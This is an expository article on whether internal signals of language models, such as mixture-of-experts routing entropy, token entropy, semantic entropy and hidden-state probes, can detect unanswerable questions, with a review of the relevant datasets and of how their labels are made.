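# Routing entropy and other internal signals of uncertainty, and whether they can detect unanswerable queries

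## What a network computes besides its answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each item in its vocabulary comes next. Along the way, it computes many other quantities, most of which users never see. Researchers study these as possible warning signals because the finished text is often a poor guide to whether the model had any basis for its answer. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, report that language models routinely answer questions that nobody could answer from the information given.

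Nobody has walked on Mars, so no name is a correct answer to "Who was the first person to walk on Mars?" A model can still give a name and a date, in the same even prose it would use to answer the same question about the Moon. Do the network's intermediate computations differ between the two cases, and could someone use the difference to catch the bad answer?

### From a question to the next word

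Most current language models are transformers, and *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025) describes their usual pipeline. A tokeniser splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each an index number. An embedding layer, in effect a large lookup table, turns each index into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that share the same design.

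Each layer has two main parts. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, so the vector for "Mars" also comes to reflect "first person to walk on". The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, and it changes from layer to layer as the network builds up context.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the final hidden state by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. A single run from input to output is called a forward pass. Each pass yields one new token, which the system appends to the text before the next pass, so an answer of twenty tokens takes twenty passes. The first pass processes only the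 question and computes hidden states at every layer, so a detector can score the question before any of the answer exists.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Many recent models replace the one large feed-forward network in a layer with a mixture of experts (MoE), which consists of N smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router. For each token, the router scores the experts and selects the top few. Developers like this design because it lets them add parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, without a matching increase in computation, since most experts are not used for any one token.

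Let h be a token's hidden state after the attention part has updated it. The router multiplies h by a learned matrix W, which gives one score per expert. A softmax turns the scores into weights g₁ to g_N that sum to one. The k experts with the largest weights run on h, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights:

g = softmax(W h)

MoE(h) = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), where i runs over the k experts with the largest weights

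Here Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i. The network adds the result to the hidden state it passes to the next layer.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them, and the scores for some token are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax gives weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer's output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. Some models rescale these two weights to sum to one, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the rescaled formula. Rescaling doesn't change which experts are chosen.

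OLMoE-1B-7B is a convenient real example because its weights, training data and code are public. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) gave each layer 64 experts and ran 8 of them for each token, so a token uses 1.3 billion of the model's 6.9 billion parameters. The model has 16 layers, so its routers compute 1,024 weights for every token. These numbers differ in other models. In the comparison by Yoon and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, and GPT-OSS-20B runs 4 of 32 in each of 24.

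A forward pass through an MoE model therefore yields router weights and separate expert outputs, in addition to the hidden states, attention weights and next-token probabilities that any transformer computes. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, used these quantities to build a detector of hallucinations (fluent text that is false or unsupported). They included the router because an even spread of weights may indicate that no expert is clearly suited to a token, and hence that the model's knowledge of the input is limited. However, the router could spread the weights just as evenly for a token that several experts handle equally well.

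### Entropy and the two kinds of uncertainty

Entropy is the usual measure of how evenly a distribution spreads. For probabilities p₁ to p_N it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If two outcomes have probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. It falls to 0.47 bits when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to zero when one outcome is certain. The maximum for N outcomes is log N, so a router with 64 experts has a maximum entropy of 6 bits. Output entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, and routing entropy is the entropy of a router's weights for one token at one layer.

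Entropy alone does not show why a distribution is spread out, and researchers commonly distinguish two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example "Will this fair coin land heads?", for which no further context or training could improve on 50 percent. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) uses test questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" That question has a definite answer, so a model that splits its probability evenly between two candidates could improve with more data, but its entropy would still be 1 bit, the same as for the coin.

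A model may have learned an answer thoroughly and still spread its probability over several correct ways to phrase it. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) counts this as aleatoric uncertainty. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a useful foundation, but too crude for language models.

The Mars question fits neither heading well, because it involves no chance process and no additional training data would supply the missing name. The model may also put nearly all its probability on one wrong continuation instead of spreading it over several, so a good measure of uncertainty may fail to detect that the question is unanswerable.

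### Probes and how to score them

An entropy comes straight from a formula. A hidden state is a long vector with no labelled parts, so researchers usually train a probe on it: a small classifier, most often linear, that predicts some property from the vector. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of how reasoning steps carry over into direct answers, writes the standard version as

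p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The probe takes the entries of the hidden state h, standardised to a common scale, and multiplies each by a learned weight. It then sums the products, adds a constant b, and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the property holds.

Kamiński and colleagues use a typical procedure. They collect questions labeled "answerable" or "unanswerable", run the model once on each prompt without generating an answer, and save the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer. They then fit a probe at one layer, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting, and test it on questions held out from training. The language model does not change.

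To compare probes with entropies, researchers need a measure that works for any score. The most common is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counted as half. Suppose three unanswerable questions (the positives) score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three answerable ones (the negatives) score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three negative scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two, so the positive has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs and the AUROC is 0.78.

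Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the example would leave it at 0.78. A high AUROC therefore does not show that a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance, or at which score the system should decline to answer.

### Present, readable, used

Papers on internal signals often state that a model "knows" a question has no answer. This can mean that the information is present in the network, that an outside observer can read it, or that the model itself acts on it. These are separate claims, and the evidence for each is different in kind.

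Presence is the weakest of the three. In a network without random steps, the prompt and the fixed weights determine every hidden state. *Before the Choice* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for claims about what models represent in advance, therefore disclaims the idea that hidden states hold knowledge absent from the input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concluded that, under a mild assumption, the vectors inside a language model contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. On that view, finding information about answerability in hidden states is no discovery if the prompt already contains it. The network can, however, put that information in a form that is easier to extract.

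There is still reason to look inside the network, because each later stage of the computation can lose information and cannot restore it. The final hidden state therefore holds at least as much information as the logits, and the logits at least as much as the chosen word. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example of a classifier that always outputs class zero, so its output carries no information about the correct class, even though its second logit determines that class exactly.

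Information in a network is readable if an observer with a particular tool can recover it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on trials where a model had just chosen the wrong candidate answer. In one condition, a linear probe on the last layer picked the correct candidate 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the chance rate. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five models on 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rested on a false premise and so should get no answer. Classifiers trained on the models' confidence in their answers reached AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58. Probes on the hidden states reached 0.69 to 0.73, against 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the words of the question. So something readable differed inside these models beyond what that simple word classifier picked up, though the difference was moderate.

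Researchers disagree about how simple a probe should be. Many prefer linear probes because a more powerful classifier might learn to solve the task itself instead of reading out what the network has already computed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects this distinction and recommends the best probe available. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone who wants to conclude that the model represents unanswerability, but less to someone building a detector, because a warning is useful whether the network or the probe does the computation.

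The third claim, use, requires that the information affect what the model does. A probe's accuracy can neither establish this nor rule it out. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the vectors for the objects, but replacing those vectors no longer changed the model's prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the prediction even though probes recovered little.

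To test whether a model uses an internal signal, researchers change its hidden states and observe how its behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain (decline to answer). They averaged the hidden states from 25 trials in which the model strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, and from 25 trials in which the margin was narrow, and used the difference between the two averages as a "confidence" vector. They then added or subtracted this vector while the model worked through 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5 percent of them with the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0 percent with the strongest push towards high confidence. This shows that confidence affects abstention, but because every question had a correct answer, it doesn't show whether the model can detect that a question has none.

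*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) describes a direction in the hidden states that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, and shows that shifting the hidden states along it makes models abstain. It is less clear how much models rely on this direction without the intervention, because a model that relied on it fully would already decline the Mars question. An external detector can use the signal even if the model does not rely on it, and is most useful where the model would otherwise answer despite the signal.

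## Deciding what the detector should catch

Researchers have to decide which questions count as unanswerable before they can test whether a signal detects them. The word covers several situations that have little in common except that the model should not simply answer. A maths problem may lack a number, a document may not contain the fact a user wants, or the question may concern something nobody has found out. Kamiński and colleagues call these different grounds of unanswerability. They found that probes carry over more reliably between datasets with the same ground than between datasets with different ones, so success on one ground is weak evidence of success on the others.

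### Grounds of unanswerability

In some problems the question itself omits information. Joshua buys 25 oranges for $12.50 and sells them for 60 cents each; what is his profit on each apple? The example comes from UMWP (Unanswerable Math Word Problem), a dataset that Sun, Yin and colleagues built from four collections of school-level problems and describe in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (2024). Half of its 5,200 problems have no definite answer. Of these, 49 percent contain a vague quantity such as "some emails", 32 percent lack a necessary fact, and 11 percent set impossible conditions, such as triangles with no height. Another 4 percent switch objects, as in Joshua's case, and 5 percent break off before the question is complete. A detector could spot the incomplete questions by how they end, without understanding the arithmetic.

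SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math) applies the same five categories to harder material. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems so that they no longer had an answer. They let o3-mini choose the type of edit, or refuse if every edit would be obvious, such as changing a clock to show 25:15.

In other cases the supplied text omits the answer. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* represents each input as a pair (c, q) of a context and a question, with a label y that is 1 if c lacks the information needed to answer q and 0 otherwise. The same question can therefore be answerable with one context and unanswerable with another.

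The best-known dataset of this kind is SQuAD 2.0 (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), introduced in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018). Crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that a given Wikipedia paragraph could not answer. Each question had to fit the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a decoy, a tempting wrong answer of the right type. One question is what a 1937 whaling treaty was called. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, and the decoy is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which appears a few words later. When people or computer systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched these decoys.

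*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) uses questions that take two to four steps to answer. To find out who succeeded the first President of Namibia, for example, a reader must first identify Sam Nujoma and then find his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs of context. To make an unanswerable version, Trivedi and colleagues picked one step and ensured that none of the paragraphs contained its answer.

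An "unanswerable" label of this kind means only that the supplied text lacks the answer. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* includes a question about when the NBA added the three-point line, paired with a passage about an indoor soccer league. The correct label is "unanswerable", although the NBA adopted the line in 1979 and a large model has very probably learned the date. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) sorted 800 unanswerable questions from two collections of real queries by cause, and in some cases the answer was on the web but the search had not retrieved the right article. This label is what a developer of a document-search assistant needs, but it is of little use for testing whether a model can recognise the limits of human knowledge.

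That last aim requires questions to which nobody knows the answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents SelfAware, a dataset with 1,032 such questions collected from sites such as Quora, including whether we are alone in the universe. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduces KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions), for which crowdworkers wrote 3,437 more, including one about which stock will perform best over the next ten years. Some of these labels will become wrong over time, since the stock question will have an answer in ten years.

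Both datasets mix questions that are unanswerable for different reasons. When Yin and colleagues sorted 100 of their unanswerable questions by hand, 10 percent were maths problems with too many unknowns, which belong with UMWP. KUQ contains 577 ambiguous questions and 520 with a false assumption, and Kamiński and colleagues left out both groups so that the remaining questions would be unanswerable for the same reason. They kept the 676 "controversial" questions, such as how to describe happiness. That question has many reasonable answers, and it is not obvious that a system should decline to answer it.

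False premises fit none of the three grounds well. The right reply to the Mars question, for example, is a correction. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets, therefore lists false premises separately from unknown answers and underspecified questions. The usual source of false premises that people actually believe is *CREPE* (2022), a set of Reddit questions in which annotators marked each mistaken assumption. Wagner found confidence to be nearly useless on these questions, and asking Qwen2.5-7B directly whether the premises were sound helped little. Its average score was 0.93 for questions with sound premises and 0.84 for questions with unsound ones.

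### Answers that exist but this model lacks

A model may never have learned the answer to the question about the 2010 IEEE award, or to any question about events after its training data end. A newer model, or the same model with a search tool, could easily answer such a question, so no fixed label on the question can be right for all of them.

SelfAware shows how easily this case can be mislabeled. Yin and colleagues took their answerable questions from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, reasoning that language models should know the answers because they train on Wikipedia, which contains them. Without a passage to read, GPT-4 got only 42.64 percent right, though on a small sample, and the much smaller text-ada-001 got 2.48 percent. Under SelfAware's labels, flagging any of the questions GPT-4 could not answer would have been a false alarm, even though declining would have been the better response.

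To study gaps in a model's knowledge, a researcher has to run that model on questions with known answers and record which ones it keeps getting wrong. The resulting labels apply only to that model. Repeated failure is imperfect evidence of a gap, because a model may have learned a fact and still fail to produce it when the question is worded unusually.

### Wrong, invented, unfamiliar or hard

Many studies test their signals on a related target instead of unanswerable questions, often because it is easier to label. Errors, invented text, unfamiliar inputs and hard questions all overlap with unanswerable questions, so it is easy to mistake a result on one for a result on another.

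Correctness is a property of the model's output. If a model replies "1979" to the NBA question, it is right about basketball even though the soccer passage doesn't support the answer. A model that makes a mistake in a long multiplication gives a wrong answer to an answerable question. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) score answerability and answer quality separately. For answerability, they count any attempt to answer, right or wrong, as a judgement that the question is answerable. A model that declined every unanswerable question and answered all the others wrongly would still get a perfect answerability score.

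A hallucinated span is a stretch of generated text, so it exists only once the model has written something. A model that declines the Mars question has invented nothing, but the question still has no answer. A model can also hallucinate when a question is answerable, for example by correctly naming Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon and then adding a quotation he never uttered. Sun and colleagues present UMWP as a hallucination benchmark and treat an answer to an unanswerable problem as a hallucination. This approach is reasonable, but it leaves out everything a model makes up while answering ordinary questions.

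An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data the model was trained or tuned on. The Mars question looks familiar because it has the same form as countless trivia questions. A simple sum written in a rare dialect would be out-of-distribution for most models but still have an answer. Some datasets control better than others for differences in familiarity between answerable and unanswerable questions. The crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions saw answerable ones about the same paragraph and were encouraged to imitate them. SelfAware and KUQ take their answerable questions from older datasets and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so a detector could score well by recognising the source's style.

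A problem's difficulty is how likely the model is to fail at it. The problem about Joshua's apples involves only simple arithmetic but has no solution. Shi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 674 olympiad-level problems that all have answers, and the model solved about a quarter. A detector that flagged the whole set as too hard would have blocked roughly 170 correct answers.

### How researchers make the labels

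Answerability labels usually start from human judgement, and their error rate is seldom negligible. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 SQuAD 2.0 questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7 had an answer. For MuSiQue, one member of the team judged 50 items by hand and agreed with the label on 45. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* examined cases where its detector and the labels disagreed, and in 26 percent of them the label was wrong. Some apparent detector errors are therefore annotator errors, though the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset should be lower, because mislabelled items tend to show up as disagreements.

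Researchers can require more agreement among annotators. For SelfAware, Yin and colleagues began with 2,858 candidate questions and kept only the 1,032 that all three annotators considered unanswerable. This removes many labeling mistakes, but it also tends to remove borderline questions, which would be the hardest for a detector to classify. A detector may therefore score higher on SelfAware than it would on the questions people bring to a chatbot.

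Pairing questions with paragraphs automatically is cheaper than annotation. Slobodkin and colleagues took questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches, and paired each with the most similar paragraph in the same article, excluding those that annotators had marked as containing the answer. The similarity makes the test harder because a detector can't rely on a mismatch in topic to identify unanswerable questions. It also raises the risk that the chosen paragraph answers the question in different wording.

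A language model can do the editing or the judging. Two members of Shi's team reviewed 300 edited problems and found that o3-mini had made a valid unanswerable version 86.93 percent of the time, compared with 66.78 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's failures were mostly problems that still had an answer or were trivially broken. The reviewers agreed with each other only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.519 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Many of the originals are olympiad problems, and showing that an edited version no longer has a solution takes real mathematical work.

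Errors on that scale limit how well a detector can score by recognising unanswerable problems alone. Suppose 13 percent of the problems labelled unanswerable had answers, while every "answerable" label was right. A perfect detector would rank the other 87 percent above all the answerable problems but could do no better than chance on the mislabelled ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.94. A higher score would suggest that the detector had picked up traces of the editing. For their own test set, Shi and colleagues used 246 unanswerable problems that people had verified.

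Some labels describe the model's reply instead of the question. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* used GPT-4o mini to decide whether a reply was an abstention or an attempt to answer. Yin and colleagues compared each reply with a list of uncertain phrases and counted a close match as an expression of doubt. These methods work for measuring behaviour, but they make poor labels for answerability. Shi and colleagues found that the share of UMWP's unanswerable problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined fell from 30 percent to 8 percent after reinforcement finetuning, which rewards correct final answers. A detector trained to predict refusals would have had a different target after the finetuning, even though the problems were the same.

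### Building a minimal pair

A minimal pair is an answerable question and a copy edited as little as possible to make it unanswerable. Shi and colleagues gave o3-mini an example to imitate. In the answerable version, Suzanne runs a 5-kilometre race for charity, and her parents promise $10 for the first kilometre and double the previous amount for each kilometre after that. The task is to find how much they will give if she finishes. The payments are $10, $20, $40, $80 and $160, so the answer is $310.

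The edit deletes the length, so that Suzanne now runs "a race". If the race is n kilometres long, her parents give

10 + 20 + … + 10 · 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 10(2ⁿ − 1)

dollars. This comes to $70 for three kilometres, $310 for five and $10,230 for ten, and nothing in the edited problem determines n. The next step is to check that common knowledge cannot restore the missing fact. "A marathon" would have failed as an edit, because a reader can supply the distance. The instructions to o3-mini therefore required it to try to solve its own edited version and to edit again if it succeeded. They also banned words such as "unspecified", which would give the label away.

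The two versions have the same characters, story, final question and method of solution, so a detector that responds to topic, genre or difficulty should give them nearly the same score. If the score reliably rises from the complete version to the edited one across many such pairs, the cause must be the edit or something that follows from it.

It does not rule out all of them. Suzanne's edited problem contains one number fewer than the original, and a detector trained on thousands of such deletions could learn to count numbers. Rajpurkar and colleagues have evidence that small edits are not enough if they all follow one pattern, because systems learn the pattern easily. They trained question-answering systems on unanswerable questions made by a fixed rule, which swapped names, numbers and adjectives for similar or opposite words. The best system reached an F1 score (a combined measure of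 precision and recall) of 89.6 on those questions together with answerable ones, against 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0, where people had written the unanswerable questions freely.

MuSiQue's pairs are cleaner in this respect because the question stays the same word for word and only the paragraphs differ. In the version Kamiński and colleagues used, the most similar paragraph without the answer replaces the paragraph that supports one step. On these pairs and on SUM's, a classifier given only the words did no better than guessing. A model may still have learned in training that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma, so the pair tests whether a signal responds to the missing evidence, not whether the model could produce the name.

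Pairs also allow stricter scoring. Trivedi and colleagues give a system credit for a pair only if it judges both versions correctly. A system that calls everything unanswerable gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs.

For questions that nobody can answer, SelfAware and KUQ contain no such pairs, and Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the field needs a set with matched wording. The Moon and Mars questions differ by a single word, so they might serve as a model for the false-premise part of that set. A detector could still learn to flag the word "Mars", so the set would also need answerable questions about Mars, such as which rover landed there first.

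The table pairs each target with suitable data. A "positive result" means that a signal separates the two classes well on held-out questions.

| Target | Suitable dataset | What a positive result would show |
|---|---|---|
| The question omits information | SUM as minimal pairs; UMWP | The signal differs between complete and incomplete problems |
| The supplied text omits the answer | MuSiQue as minimal pairs; SQuAD 2.0 | The signal depends on whether the text supports an answer, even where the model may remember one |
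| Nobody knows | SelfAware; KUQ without its ambiguous and false-assumption questions | The signal separates open questions from factual ones, or only the sources they came from |
| The premise is false | CREPE | The signal responds to mistaken assumptions in real users' questions |
| This model lacks the answer | TriviaQA, with new labels for each model | The signal tracks gaps in one model's knowledge |
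| The answer is wrong | Problems with known answers, with each reply marked right or wrong | The signal predicts errors on questions that have answers |
| Part of the answer is invented | Generated answers with the unsupported spans marked | The signal locates unsupported text once the model has written it |
| The input is unfamiliar | Answerable questions from familiar and unfamiliar sources | The signal responds to novelty |
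| The question is hard | Answerable problems at several levels of difficulty | The signal responds to difficulty |

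## Starting with the output: token entropy and agreement between samples

The next-token distribution is the easiest signal to collect, because the model computes it for every token it writes. A measure taken from the router or the hidden states is worth the extra effort only if it performs better. Researchers have mostly tested whether output-based measures predict wrong answers, and much less often whether they detect questions that have no answer.

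### From one token to a whole answer

Each token has its own output entropy, so a score for a whole answer has to combine several of them. Researchers usually take the mean, and sometimes the peak. Perplexity is a related score that uses only the probabilities of the tokens the model actually wrote. For an answer of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability of token t given everything before it. If every token in an answer had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had picked from four equally likely tokens each time. The minimum is 1, for an answer in which every token was certain.

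Both scores mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. Suppose someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon. It starts its answer with "Neil" or "The", each with probability 0.5, and every later token is certain. Counting each word as one token, the two possible answers get these scores:

| | "Neil Armstrong" | "The first person to walk on the Moon was Neil Armstrong" |
|---|---|---|
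| Number of tokens | 2 | 11 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean output entropy | 0.50 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Perplexity | 1.41 | 1.07 |

Both answers name Armstrong, so the model is sure of the fact. But the first token has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as if the model were split evenly between Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin. The longer answer also looks more certain than the shorter one, but only because it has more low-entropy tokens to average with the uncertain first token.

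Without the division by length, the bias would reverse and long answers would look doubtful, because each extra token can only lower the probability of the whole answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) divide by length but acknowledge that the practice has little theoretical justification.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

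Semantic entropy is meant to remove the part of the entropy that comes from wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues made it widely known. It is meant to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

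The method starts by sampling several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten, plus one at a low temperature (a setting that favours the most likely tokens) to represent the model's best answer.

It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together when the question asks for France's capital, although without the question "Paris" doesn't imply the full sentence. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge whether one answer implied another. The procedure compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

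The last step is to take the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), where c runs over the groups

P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, rescaled so that the groups sum to one. If a commercial model's probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace P(c). Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well. The two answers about the Moon form a single group, so their semantic entropy is zero. If seven of ten answers about sotorasib were G12C and three were G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.88 bits.

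The grouping requires judgement and can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups because the year does not imply the day, so it raised a false alarm.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five question datasets without giving the models any passages to read. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over the wordings and 0.687 for a probe on the final hidden state, trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. These results count only against simple probes that read the end of the network.

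The improvement requires much more computation, because the system has to generate ten extra answers and make up to 90 judgements about whether one answer implies another. The system also cannot score a question until the model has answered it. Some researchers have tried to avoid the extra computation by training probes to predict semantic entropy from a single forward pass.

For unanswerable questions, the more serious problem is that semantic entropy only detects disagreement between sampled answers. If a model is asked repeatedly who first walked on Mars, its semantic entropy is zero whether it invents the same astronaut every time or correctly replies every time that nobody has. A question such as how to describe happiness may produce ten different, reasonable answers and therefore a high score.

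Farquhar and colleagues did not test this case, since they used version 1.1 of SQuAD, which has no unanswerable questions. They explained that the unanswerable questions added in version 2.0 do not in practice cause confabulations, because the question writers designed them to induce mistakes. This is plausible, since each of those questions comes with a decoy, and a model that gives the same decoy in all ten samples has low semantic entropy. The 0.790 is therefore not evidence that semantic entropy would detect such questions.

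### Short answers and long solutions

Token entropy can fail even at predicting errors. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested seven pairs of models small enough to run on a laptop. Each pair combined a small model of 360 million to 1 billion parameters with a larger "expert" model and answered questions from five datasets, most of them multiple-choice. In 32 of the 35 combinations of pair and dataset (91 percent), the small model's mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits, whether its answers were right or wrong. The 35 results are not all independent, because the seven pairs contain only four different small models.

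Semantic entropy varied much more. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to choose the best ending for a passage. It answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but the correct answer was B. Five more samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits, where the maximum was 2.32. This exceeded Mudgal's threshold, the average semantic entropy of correctly answered calibration questions, so the system passed the question to Qwen2.5-3B, which answered B.

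These two measurements are hard to reconcile. The entropy over complete answers is the sum of the token entropies, averaged over the possible answers, and grouping answers by meaning can only lower it. If each token in these short answers had a probability above 0.999, as Mudgal reports, the model should have given the same answer nearly every time. The study also sampled only from the smallest set of tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability. That set would have contained a single token, so the answers would have been identical. The model instead gave four different letters in five tries, which suggests that the recorded entropies did not describe the distribution that produced the samples. Mudgal does not explain the discrepancy, so the 91 percent figure may partly reflect how the study measured entropy.

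Sending uncertain questions to the larger model often improved accuracy. The largest gain was on a school science test, where accuracy rose 50 percentage points, from 15 to 65 percent, when SmolLM2-360M passed questions to Phi-3.5-mini. This pairing gained an average of 26 points over the five datasets, but SmolLM2-360M gained only 3 when it passed questions to SmolLM2-1.7B, a larger model from the same family, so much of the benefit came from the quality of the larger model. None of the seven methods compared sent every question, or a random selection, to the larger model, so the results do not show how much the uncertainty score contributed. On one dataset, the system sent 80 percent of the questions to the larger model. The samples were also small, at 20 to 50 questions per combination.

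Semantic entropy also failed for one model, Gemma 3 1B, which gave the same answer in nearly every sample even when it was wrong. The system therefore could not use the model's score to decide when to hand a question over. The extra sampling also meant that the system typically used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for the small model alone.

Token entropy was more informative in an experiment with longer answers. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a method that finds likely mistakes in a chain of reasoning and regenerates the text from those points. To check whether entropy could guide the method, they sampled 20 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH500 dataset. They tested how well three summaries of token entropy ranked wrong solutions above correct ones. The AUROC was 0.677 for the peak entropy, 0.724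 for the largest rise from one token to the next, and 0.746 for the mean.

The peak is probably the weakest of the three because correct solutions also have high peaks. The most uncertain token in a correct solution had an average entropy of 3.15 nats, equivalent to an even choice among 23 tokens. Most solutions evidently reach a point with many possible continuations, and often the choice may only be about wording.

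Ding and colleagues also compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. The model produced both for 463 problems, and the wrong solutions had higher mean entropy on 88 percent of them. The difficulty of the problem can't explain this difference. But every problem in the set has an answer, so the comparison doesn't show whether an unsolvable problem would raise the entropy of all its solutions.

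Entropy also tended to be lower when the model failed a problem it almost never solved than when it made a mistake on one it usually solved. Consistent errors are therefore the hardest to detect, as they are with semantic entropy.

Response length is the most likely reason why token entropy worked here and not in Mudgal's tests. A worked solution contains many decisions, but a single-letter answer contains only one, so if the model is overconfident about that letter, no other token can reveal the problem. Mudgal similarly notes that small models tend to skip the reasoning and answer immediately. But Ding and colleagues also used a larger model, and they computed entropy over the whole vocabulary before applying any sampling filter, while Mudgal used only the 20 highest-scoring tokens. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

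High entropy does not simply mark the hard parts of a problem either. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict a maths problem's difficulty rating from the hidden state of its last token. When they applied the probe to individual tokens during generation, the tokens it rated as difficult differed markedly from those with high entropy. This evidence comes from case studies, and a probe trained on whole problems may be unreliable on single tokens within a solution.

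### An entropy for every layer

Output entropy describes only the distribution at the end of the network. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) computes a comparable number at every layer using the logit lens. This technique converts a hidden state from partway through the network into next-token probabilities with the model's own output matrix, as if no layers remained. The entropies of these intermediate distributions, listed from first layer to last, form an entropy profile, so a model with 16 layers yields 16 numbers for each token.

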